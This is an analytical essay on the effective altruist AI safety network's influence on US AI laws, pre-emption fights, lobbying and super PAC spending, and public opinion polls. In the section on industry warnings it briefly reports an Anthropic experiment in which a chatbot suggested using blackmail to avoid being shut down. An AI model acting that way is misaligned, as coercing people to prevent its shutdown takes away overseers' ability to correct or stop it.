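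The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which in California means helping to write and promote it. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to effective altruism, reprints part of a Pirate Wires article arguing that the center "drafted the bill in all but name". According to the article, legislators felt they had to act after ChatGPT appeared, and almost all the groups then working on AI policy had ties to effective altruism. Legislators listened to these groups, it says, "because they were the only ones who showed up".

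The article also quotes Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the center, who said that the center set up its lobbying arm after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. The remark confirms how closely they worked together, but also suggests that politicians sought help. Wiener knew whom to ask because, according to the article, he had worked with effective altruists on housing for years.

From the New World exaggerates when it describes nearly everyone outside effective altruism as an opponent of SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. The opposition was still formidable and included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun.

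Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly to meet objections from Anthropic. He dropped a planned state agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, and argued that a small model used for something dangerous might do more damage.

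California would probably not have had a bill like this in 2024 without the Center for AI Safety, so the center had a large influence, but the bill did not become law.

### The state laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including Fei-Fei Li, to advise him on AI rules. Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The law does not require audits or a way to shut models down, and it creates no special liability for catastrophes.

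Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and had little to lose by doing so, because the leading companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. The movement had helped start that practice. In 2023, ARC Evals urged companies to commit in advance to stronger safeguards as their models became more capable. Someone comparing the groups' requests with the law would miss that earlier influence, because by 2025 the plans looked like the companies' own idea.

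New York's RAISE Act was rewritten in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million and removed the ban on release. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents.

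Illinois went further with SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The movement had backed audits early, but they had failed with California's SB 1047 two years before. By 2026, Illinois legislators had two existing laws to copy and needed much less help from outside experts than Wiener did in 2024.

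| Case | What safety groups sought | What governments did | Others who backed or shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK summit, 2023 | A pause in training, among some campaigners | Signed a declaration and set up a testing institute | Sunak, security officials and AI companies |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Licences for the strongest models | Required reports, until Trump revoked the order | White House officials, and civil rights groups on other parts |
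| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, audits, a way to shut models down, and liability | Weakened it, passed it and vetoed it | Wiener, Musk and an actors' union |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Enacted it | Newsom's academic advisers and Anthropic |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Large fines and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Enacted it with smaller fines and no such ban | State legislators and Hochul |
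| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Independent audits | Enacted it, with audits from 2028 | State legislators |
| Federal pre-emption, 2025–26 | In most groups, no override of state laws | Congress has not passed an override | Governors, unions and child safety groups |

### The fight over pre-emption

Pre-emption is when a federal law or order overrides state laws. National companies want one set of rules instead of fifty. Opponents of strict rules have another reason to like pre-emption, since a weak federal law could override strong state ones.

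In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. The result was less secure than the margin makes it look, because many senators joined the winning side only after Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew from a compromise the night before. Blackburn was concerned about children's safety and musicians' rights, not human extinction. Several Republican governors had also objected to the ban. The AI safety groups opposed it too, but the other opponents might well have won without them.

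Republicans were circulating similar language again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They failed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California had the most at stake because it had enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state. A president can't repeal a state law, but he can send federal lawyers to challenge it in court or threaten to withhold money.

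ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the threats. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned against the AI industry's election spending and won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

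On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, the leading developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

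Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The bill would set uniform national standards, with requirements that depend on the developer's size and include independent audits and reports of serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

By September, Senate negotiators were considering something stronger. Their draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), and override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. RAND's experts wanted a similar power to block models in 2023, but Anthropic (2026) now asks for one too, so the draft doesn't show who persuaded the negotiators.

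Congress has not settled the matter. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. A bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, so neither party can pass its preferred version alone.

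### The quarrel over the federal draft

The June draft also divided people who want strict rules for advanced AI. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes the draft as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws, with better enforcement and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He admits he liked it. For someone who cares mainly about preventing catastrophe, giving up some state laws in return might be worthwhile.

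Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to the Public First election committees, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements did not mention the draft's safety rules and linked pre-emption to murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht gives two reasons for this strategy. The groups expect to get a better deal later because public concern is growing. They also depend on the broad alliance that fought the 2025 ban, which includes unions, child safety groups and right-wing populists. Most of these allies would never give up state laws on chatbots or employment in exchange for rules about catastrophic risk.

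The groups' critics can also find support in this quarrel. Leicht thinks that a narrow set of tactical ideas dominates the few safety organisations with political experience in Washington, and that donors have little choice but to fund them. That suggests more coordination than the movement's public disagreements imply. But the alliance also limits the safety groups, which are not in command if unions and populists can stop them from accepting stronger federal safety rules.

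Leicht concedes that the draft would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that politicians will learn to avoid the subject, because anyone who proposes a compromise may face an advertising campaign from people who share their goal. He wants donors to fund groups that disagree with one another. For example, some people in the movement want companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, while others think releasing models gradually is the only safe course.

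### Lobbying and election spending

AI companies are spending record sums on federal lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Established technology companies spend more, with Meta alone spending $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

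| Company | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million |

*Figures from public filings, which Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* summarises from the Financial Times.*

These figures can't all be counted as industry spending against regulation. Anthropic outspends OpenAI on lobbying and asks for mandatory testing and a way to block dangerous models, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money" opposes regulation. Lobbying reports also leave out most of what the safety movement's donors pay for, such as think tank grants and fellows' salaries, which can affect policy without counting as lobbying under US disclosure rules.

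Election money is easier to compare. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but are barred from coordinating with candidates. The two dominant networks are Leading the Future, which favors light regulation and a single federal rulebook, and Public First, which favors stronger safeguards. Each also has a non-profit arm that doesn't have to name its donors.

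| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to the non-profit arm |
| Total raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent on federal races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
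| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |

*The networks' own totals come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The super PAC figures come from federal filings that Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Citation Needed's *Public First* add up, the latter as of late October.*

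Leading the Future reported raising less than twice as much as Public First, but its super PACs had raised more than six times as much as Public First's. The networks' own totals include money for their non-profit arms, which does not have to be spent on elections.

Anthropic says its $40 million may pay only for public education and policy work, and cannot be used to influence any election. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group that planned to spend $10 million on education and $10 million on elections could use a restricted $10 million gift for education and put its other money into elections. Anthropic's staff also gave about $3.2 million directly to the Public First super PACs, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

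Critics who count this as effective altruist money have to show why, since Anthropic also has commercial reasons to care about AI laws. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, both former members of Congress, lead Public First's Democratic and Republican committees, respectively.

Neither network gained much from its spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries. About 42% of it went to supporting or opposing Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who lost his New York primary to Micah Lasher. Public First outspent its rival by at least $5 million in that race, and its candidate still lost. Leading the Future saw Bores defeated, but Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and wants AI rules. He had led from the start and might have won without the network's help.

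The candidate on whom Leading the Future spent the most in a competitive November race also lost. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Much of Leading the Future's other general election spending went to safe seats, where a victory is not evidence of influence.

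Election spending can have effects that don't show up in the results. Leading the Future modeled itself on the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily against a few politicians to make others fear the same treatment. Leicht reports that political spending on AI has made some candidates avoid the subject altogether. Their silence helps opponents of regulation more than supporters, because supporters need someone to introduce a bill.

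### Other explanations for the policies

The influence of national security officials explains some of the strictest measures better than that of effective altruists. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, under an administration that was publicly hostile to effective altruism. Leicht jokes that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who attacks the movement, "doesn't really read as an Effective Altruist". If officials like these restrict advanced AI because they fear hackers or foreign powers, governments can reach similar policies without the network. The network may still have helped create the means to restrict AI, since the US testing institute began when the network's allies had the most access.

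The companies' own interests explain why the laws that passed were mild. SB 53 mostly required large developers to do things they had already promised. A national standard would also spare them the cost of following different rules in each state. But some companies opposed laws that others endorsed.

Safety incidents gave politicians a reason to act quickly. Wang reports that when Ted Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch Act, he cited the Hugging Face break-in and said the danger was "no longer theoretical". The break-in explains the FRONTIER Act less well, because Obernolte and Trahan had published their first draft seven weeks before anyone outside the companies knew about the incident.

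Public opposition made pre-emption politically risky. In a November 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, 57% of voters opposed using the defence bill to block state AI laws and 19% supported it. Even Trump voters opposed it, by 43% to 25%. These figures appear in *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, a collection of polls from Public Citizen. The group campaigns for regulation, but the results fit the broad support for AI rules in polls by organisations that do not. In the midterms, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats.

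Public opinion can explain why politicians wanted to regulate AI, but not the details of their laws. No group of voters asked for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Someone with technical knowledge had to suggest it, and in 2023 many of the people who could had ties to the AI safety movement.

### Early advice and later defeats

The best argument that the network was decisive is that its experts had proposals ready when governments needed them, before most politicians had a view. Early choices can last. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act also used, and which remained in use after the order was revoked. Legislators who began with these texts spent more time debating how strictly to regulate the largest models than whether to regulate models themselves or only their uses.

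The European Union offers a rough comparison. Its officials proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and based it mainly on uses such as hiring and policing. They added special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models during later negotiations, after the Future of Life Institute and others had lobbied for the law to cover such models. The timing suggests that governments would have regulated AI without the safety movement, but with less attention to catastrophe. However, ChatGPT's success could explain the change instead, since it drew attention to general-purpose models.

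The case against decisive influence is that the network had the most influence before other people took an interest. After they did, Congress did not create the licences that RAND's experts wanted, Trump revoked Biden's order, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten. Even the Pirate Wires article supports this account. It describes how Senate forums in late 2023 brought more than 150 people from universities, companies, unions and civil rights groups into the debate, after which the talk of doom in Washington calmed down.

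These defeats are strong evidence against the idea that the network orchestrated government policy. Presidents and governors outside the network rejected or weakened its most ambitious requests, and the laws that survived were acceptable to at least some of the leading companies. The defeats are still compatible with the network's early influence, because a group can change which laws politicians consider without getting the ones it wants.

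## Whether the network produced public distrust of AI

The network lost most of its fights over legislation, but it could still have changed what voters think. David Sacks claimed in November 2025 that effective altruist donors had paid to turn Americans against AI. Roytburg reports that Sacks cited as evidence polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

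That comparison is weak because the two countries differ in income, press freedom and much else. In Morning Consult's survey of 28 countries, Indians and Nigerians trusted ChatGPT far more than Americans did, although many of them speak English and can watch the same videos. Canadians trusted it less than Americans did.

A better version of the argument starts with the more than a billion dollars that donors have committed to AI safety, part of which supported reporters, online videos, polls and campaign groups. On this account, researchers whom the network had funded or trained warned of extinction, journalists quoted them, and viewers who had never heard of any donor became afraid of AI. This doesn't require anyone to have lied, and health charities have used similar methods against smoking. But the argument holds only if far fewer people would distrust AI had the donors spent nothing.

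### What the donors paid for

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is the programme most directly involved in news coverage. It pays reporters, mostly early in their careers, to cover AI in established newsrooms for several months. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, counts four fellows at *Time* and mentions others at Bloomberg, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the EA Infrastructure Fund as donors to the center.

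In 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Tarbell, but NBC disclosed the connection only after OpenAI complained. It should have done so from the start. However, people familiar with the arrangement told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors direct the fellows, and some fellows have written positively about AI or critically about Anthropic. Tarbell says it never chooses assignments or angles. Donors can still have some effect, because paying for more reporters to cover AI will probably produce more critical stories about it.

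Campaigns aimed directly at the public are newer. For most of the past decade, donors focused on persuading elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), and safety groups only recently began recruiting people with large online audiences.

| Programme | What is on record | Link to fear of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's media accelerator | 30 projects since 2025, with a plan to spend $100,000 a month | Direct |
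| ControlAI, a British campaign group | Paid for a YouTube video with 1.6 million views and a SciShow episode with 1.8 million | Direct |
| Frame Fellowship | About a dozen creators for eight weeks, with 60% of their content on AI's effects on society | Direct, though it includes topics such as jobs |
| Coefficient Giving's grants to Kurzgesagt, a science video channel | $7.3 million in three grants, 2021–23 | Unclear, since the grants' titles don't mention AI |
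| Coefficient Giving's grant to Rethink Priorities | $88,240 to test how people respond to different ways of presenting EA | None |

*The first three rows come from The Philadelphia Inquirer. The grants in the last two come from Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*, a page in an online database.*

The Future of Life Institute's accelerator plans to spend $1.2 million a year, a tiny fraction of the billion dollars in Sacks's accusation. The table leaves out Tarbell's budget and the campaign groups that pay for television advertisements. Still, most of the large grants on record went to research, training and policy work, so the billion-dollar figure is a poor measure of how much anyone spent persuading the public. Some of these programmes, including the accelerator, have only loose ties to effective altruism.

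ControlAI reached far more people by sponsoring videos than by posting its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on ControlAI's channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while the two it sponsored had 3.4 million. But ControlAI didn't persuade everyone involved. Hank Green, whose science channel ran the SciShow episode, said he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us".

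The effect of a campaign on a national poll depends on its reach and its persuasiveness:

change in the poll = share of adults reached × share of those reached who change their answer

The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. A campaign that reached 30% of adults and changed the answers of one in twenty of them would account for 1.5 points of that rise. At the same rate, a campaign that reached every adult would account for 5 points. Paid videos alone are therefore an unlikely cause, and the argument that the network produced the distrust depends on news coverage, which reaches many more people and repeats the message.

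### When the distrust began

Americans were wary of AI before these campaigns existed. As Roser notes, Pew found in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, that people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Pew changed the wording of its question in between, but that probably made little difference.

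The network already existed in 2021, and people concerned about AI risk had been publishing books and talking to journalists for years. Science fiction had been warning of murderous machines for much longer. Someone who blames the network could argue that it had already shaped public opinion by then, but they would have to show how, since the donors were mostly addressing universities and policymakers.

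The first half of 2023 offers the best support for the accusation, but Pew's surveys can't separate the effect of public warnings about AI from the effect of ChatGPT. The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause in AI development. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Both received enormous coverage. ChatGPT had appeared just before this period, and millions of people were trying it or reading about students who cheated with it.

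Search data is a little more informative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both publications and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This is weak evidence about what people believed, since they can believe a warning without looking it up, but it is better evidence that the warnings didn't make them curious about what governments might do.

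Public concern also did not rise in step with funding. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments to AI safety grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, yet the level of concern measured by Pew has barely changed since 2023. Anyone who thinks the funding caused the concern has to explain why such a large increase in funding had so little effect.

Two other polls fit the accusation better. Quinnipiac's figure for "more harm" rose by 11 points in the year when safety groups began to sponsor creators, and Gallup's rose by eight. Most of Quinnipiac's increase came from people who had previously had no opinion, as their share fell from 18% to 11% while the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%. Over the same 11 months, Quinnipiac also found that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own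 job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Sponsored videos about extinction don't easily explain why fears about work rose along with distrust.

### The reasons people give

Matthew Adelstein, the student who replied to Sacks, told Roytburg that most people's fears "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". He listed cheating, bias and job loss. Polls mostly support him. In October 2026 ABC News and its partners asked Americans which consequences of AI's growth carried a high risk.

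| Possible consequence | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| AI eliminates many jobs | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

Extinction came last, but a third of adults is still many people, and some of them may have got the idea from the network's warnings. The top answer is also connected to the AI safety movement, whose members have long warned about hacking. So has Anthropic, which publicised its own model's hacking ability in April 2026.

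Opposition to data centres is further from the network's usual messages. In March 2026, 65% of adults told Quinnipiac University that they opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. When interviewers read the opponents a list of possible reasons, 72% said electricity costs were part of their reason, 64% said water use and 41% said noise. So nearly half of all adults (72% of 65%) opposed a local data centre at least partly because of electricity costs.

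Those were the only reasons on the list. A respondent who opposed the building because it might help create a dangerous superintelligence could not say so, but could still truthfully have chosen electricity. The answers show that ordinary local objections are widespread, but not how many opponents also have larger fears. People who support a data centre also gave practical reasons, with 77% choosing job creation from their own list.

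Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as a group of marketing veterans focused on AI safety. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

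Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four random messages each time. There were 18 messages, so each person saw every message about 3.3 times on average. A message scores well if people often choose it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. Jobs and children were the best-scoring themes, and existential risk was the worst overall. Existential risk was also the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

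The method ranks messages but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is. An extinction warning could persuade many people and still rank last, behind a warning about their children. The respondents also came from opt-in panels. But the researchers belong to organisations that want the public to act on AI risk, and they would presumably have preferred to find that their gravest warning worked. The result is therefore more credible than it would be if it came from an AI company.

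Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Some groups have followed a similar strategy, running advertisements about school shootings in the fight over pre-emption. From late 2025 onwards, people's reasons for distrusting AI are therefore a less useful test of whether the network produced that distrust. A voter who says that AI threatens children may have got the idea from an advertisement that a safety group paid for.

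The timing is still evidence against the claim that the network produced public distrust of AI. In April 2025, seven months before the advice appeared, 56% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries that June, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. Campaigners who adopted these themes were using existing worries, though they could have strengthened those worries or turned them into support for particular laws.

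### Who has heard of effective altruism

Hardly anyone in the United States knew what effective altruism was in early 2025. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April that year for *Wave 2 of Pulse*, and about 12% said they had heard of effective altruism. When the researchers checked whether people really knew the term, the estimate fell to 1–2% by a lenient standard and about 1% by a strict one. An earlier post on the movement's forum, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, gives similar results for an October 2023 survey, in which about 16% claimed to have heard of it and 3% or 1% passed the checks, depending on the standard.

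The gap between how many people claim to know of effective altruism and how many actually do is unusually wide. Fewer than 2% of voters claimed to know an AI company that researchers had invented, but people may mistakenly think they have heard of "effective altruism" because both words are ordinary.

The movement's people and organisations were not much better known. In *Pulse 2024*, a survey of 4,890 adults, OpenAI and the author Sam Harris were the only listed names that more than 10% recognised, and neither owes its fame to effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, which ran the survey, has close ties to the movement, but a bias in the movement's favour is unlikely to explain such low recognition.

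Awareness has probably risen since the Pentagon began posting about the movement. *The Economist* put the movement on its cover in October 2026, according to *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), a post in the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter. Even so, the surveys make one version of the accusation very implausible, because tens of millions of Americans can't have come to distrust AI by following a movement they couldn't identify.

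The surveys don't rule out indirect influence. Few people who wear seat belts could name the organisations that campaigned for them, and fewer still could name the donors. Similarly, someone might watch a sponsored video, repeat its argument to a sister and forget where it came from. The sister would tell a survey that she had never heard of effective altruism, even though its donors' money had changed her mind. Low awareness would be expected whether the influence was large, small or absent, so it is weak evidence for any of the three.

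### Experiments with warnings of extinction

Experiments can show directly whether warnings change minds. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 different people from the online platform Prolific. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

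One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The third experiment used all three ratings.

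The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| The same (1–5) | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same (1–10) | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
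| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 seriously. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and if none of them were true, about three (69 × 0.05 = 3.45) would fall below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted values correct for this.

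The warnings increased fear of catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. That is small for one person but noticeable across a country. The researchers measured the effect soon after people read the headlines, when it was probably at its largest. Repeated warnings over several years might have a larger effect, or people might get used to them.

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test a different complaint, made in 2023 by AI ethics researchers such as Deborah Raji, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They found no consistent evidence that it does. The closest result was the fall of 0.42 in how much people thought immediate harms would matter, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment and did not appear in the larger third experiment. In all groups, participants thought AI was more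 capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

A version of the complaint may still hold, because legislators have limited time even if voters can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that the experiments tested individuals and leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

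The results partly support and partly weaken the accusation against effective altruists. The first experiment suggests that extinction warnings also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, so a campaign about extinction could increase distrust of AI more generally. The third experiment found a smaller effect that could be due to chance. But people who had read nothing already rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, so the warnings added to worries participants already had. The experiments didn't measure trust in AI companies.

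### September 2026

September 2026 brought both a wave of extinction warnings and a government campaign against the people supposedly behind them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. A day later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. In the middle of the month, the Pentagon began to attack effective altruism by name. If officials were right that the movement had manufactured the fear, exposing its role might have reduced that fear.

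Forlini wrote on 23 September that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the attacks began, citing Politico's finding that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A single poll can't show whether that share has risen. Landymore (2026) was already discussing the result on 18 September in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, so Politico's respondents also had at most a few days to react to the Pentagon's posts.

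In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of people expecting more harm than good from AI in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in the poll released on 30 September. If both polls have a margin of error of about 3.3 points, the margin for the change is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points. The true change could be anything from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three.

Even if the poll showed exactly no change, the cause would be unclear. If Coxon's warnings moved 4% of adults towards "more harm" and the officials moved another 4% away from it, the result would be the same as if neither had persuaded anybody. The question is also about daily life, and somebody who has just become afraid of extinction may still find a chatbot useful for recipes.

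Comparing the parties might be more informative, since Republicans have more reason to believe Trump's officials. Roser notes that in Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. In October, ABC News found that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for society. The gap grew from seven points to 16, which fits the idea that officials reassured some Republicans, but Pew and ABC News asked different questions. A proper test would have involved asking the same people the same question in August and October, and asking which posts they had seen.

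The evidence from September counts against the strongest version of the accusation. A thread with 169 million views spread the extinction message further than any sponsored video, yet the share of people who expected harm in their own lives did not rise sharply. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People seem able to hear that AI might kill everyone without changing their opinion of it.

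### Warnings and advertising from the industry

AI companies spread many of the same warnings. Landymore reads the Politico poll as a sign that Americans believe what AI's own leaders tell them about its dangers. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that the industry protects itself by talking about possible future harms, which draws attention away from present ones. Kayser-Bril compares this to cigarette companies, which met in New York in 1953 and chose to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research.

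The strategy would be odd for a company that wants to be liked, and it has coincided with very low trust in AI's leaders. It makes more sense if it is aimed at investors and legislators. Executives may also simply believe what they say.

The industry and the network often issue the same warnings. The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. A reader who found it frightening may have been responding to the signatures, which no campaign group could have supplied alone. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer about one based on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from Anthropic's paper, and it then reached 10 million views.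 Its effect therefore can't be attributed entirely to Anthropic's research or to Spartz's title.

Companies also pay for messages friendlier to AI. A non-profit called Build American AI reportedly pays influencers to promote American AI and present China's progress as a threat, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The group has links to a political fundraising network that technology investors support. The influencers may not always label the messages clearly, a fault critics also find in the safety groups.

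The industry also gives money to newsrooms. OpenAI and Microsoft backed a $10 million local news project in 2024 (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*, 2024), and OpenAI renewed a $5 million commitment to local journalism in July 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). These programmes mostly help newsrooms build and use AI tools. Tarbell affects coverage more directly because it pays people to report on AI, but a local editor whose software depends on OpenAI's money also has a conflict of interest.

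Opinion of AI became more negative in several polls while the industry was spending heavily on politics and promotion, though it might have become even more negative without that spending. Still, the industry's experience suggests that a large budget doesn't easily change how people feel about AI, and there is no obvious reason why the safety movement's smaller budget for public persuasion should have worked so much better.

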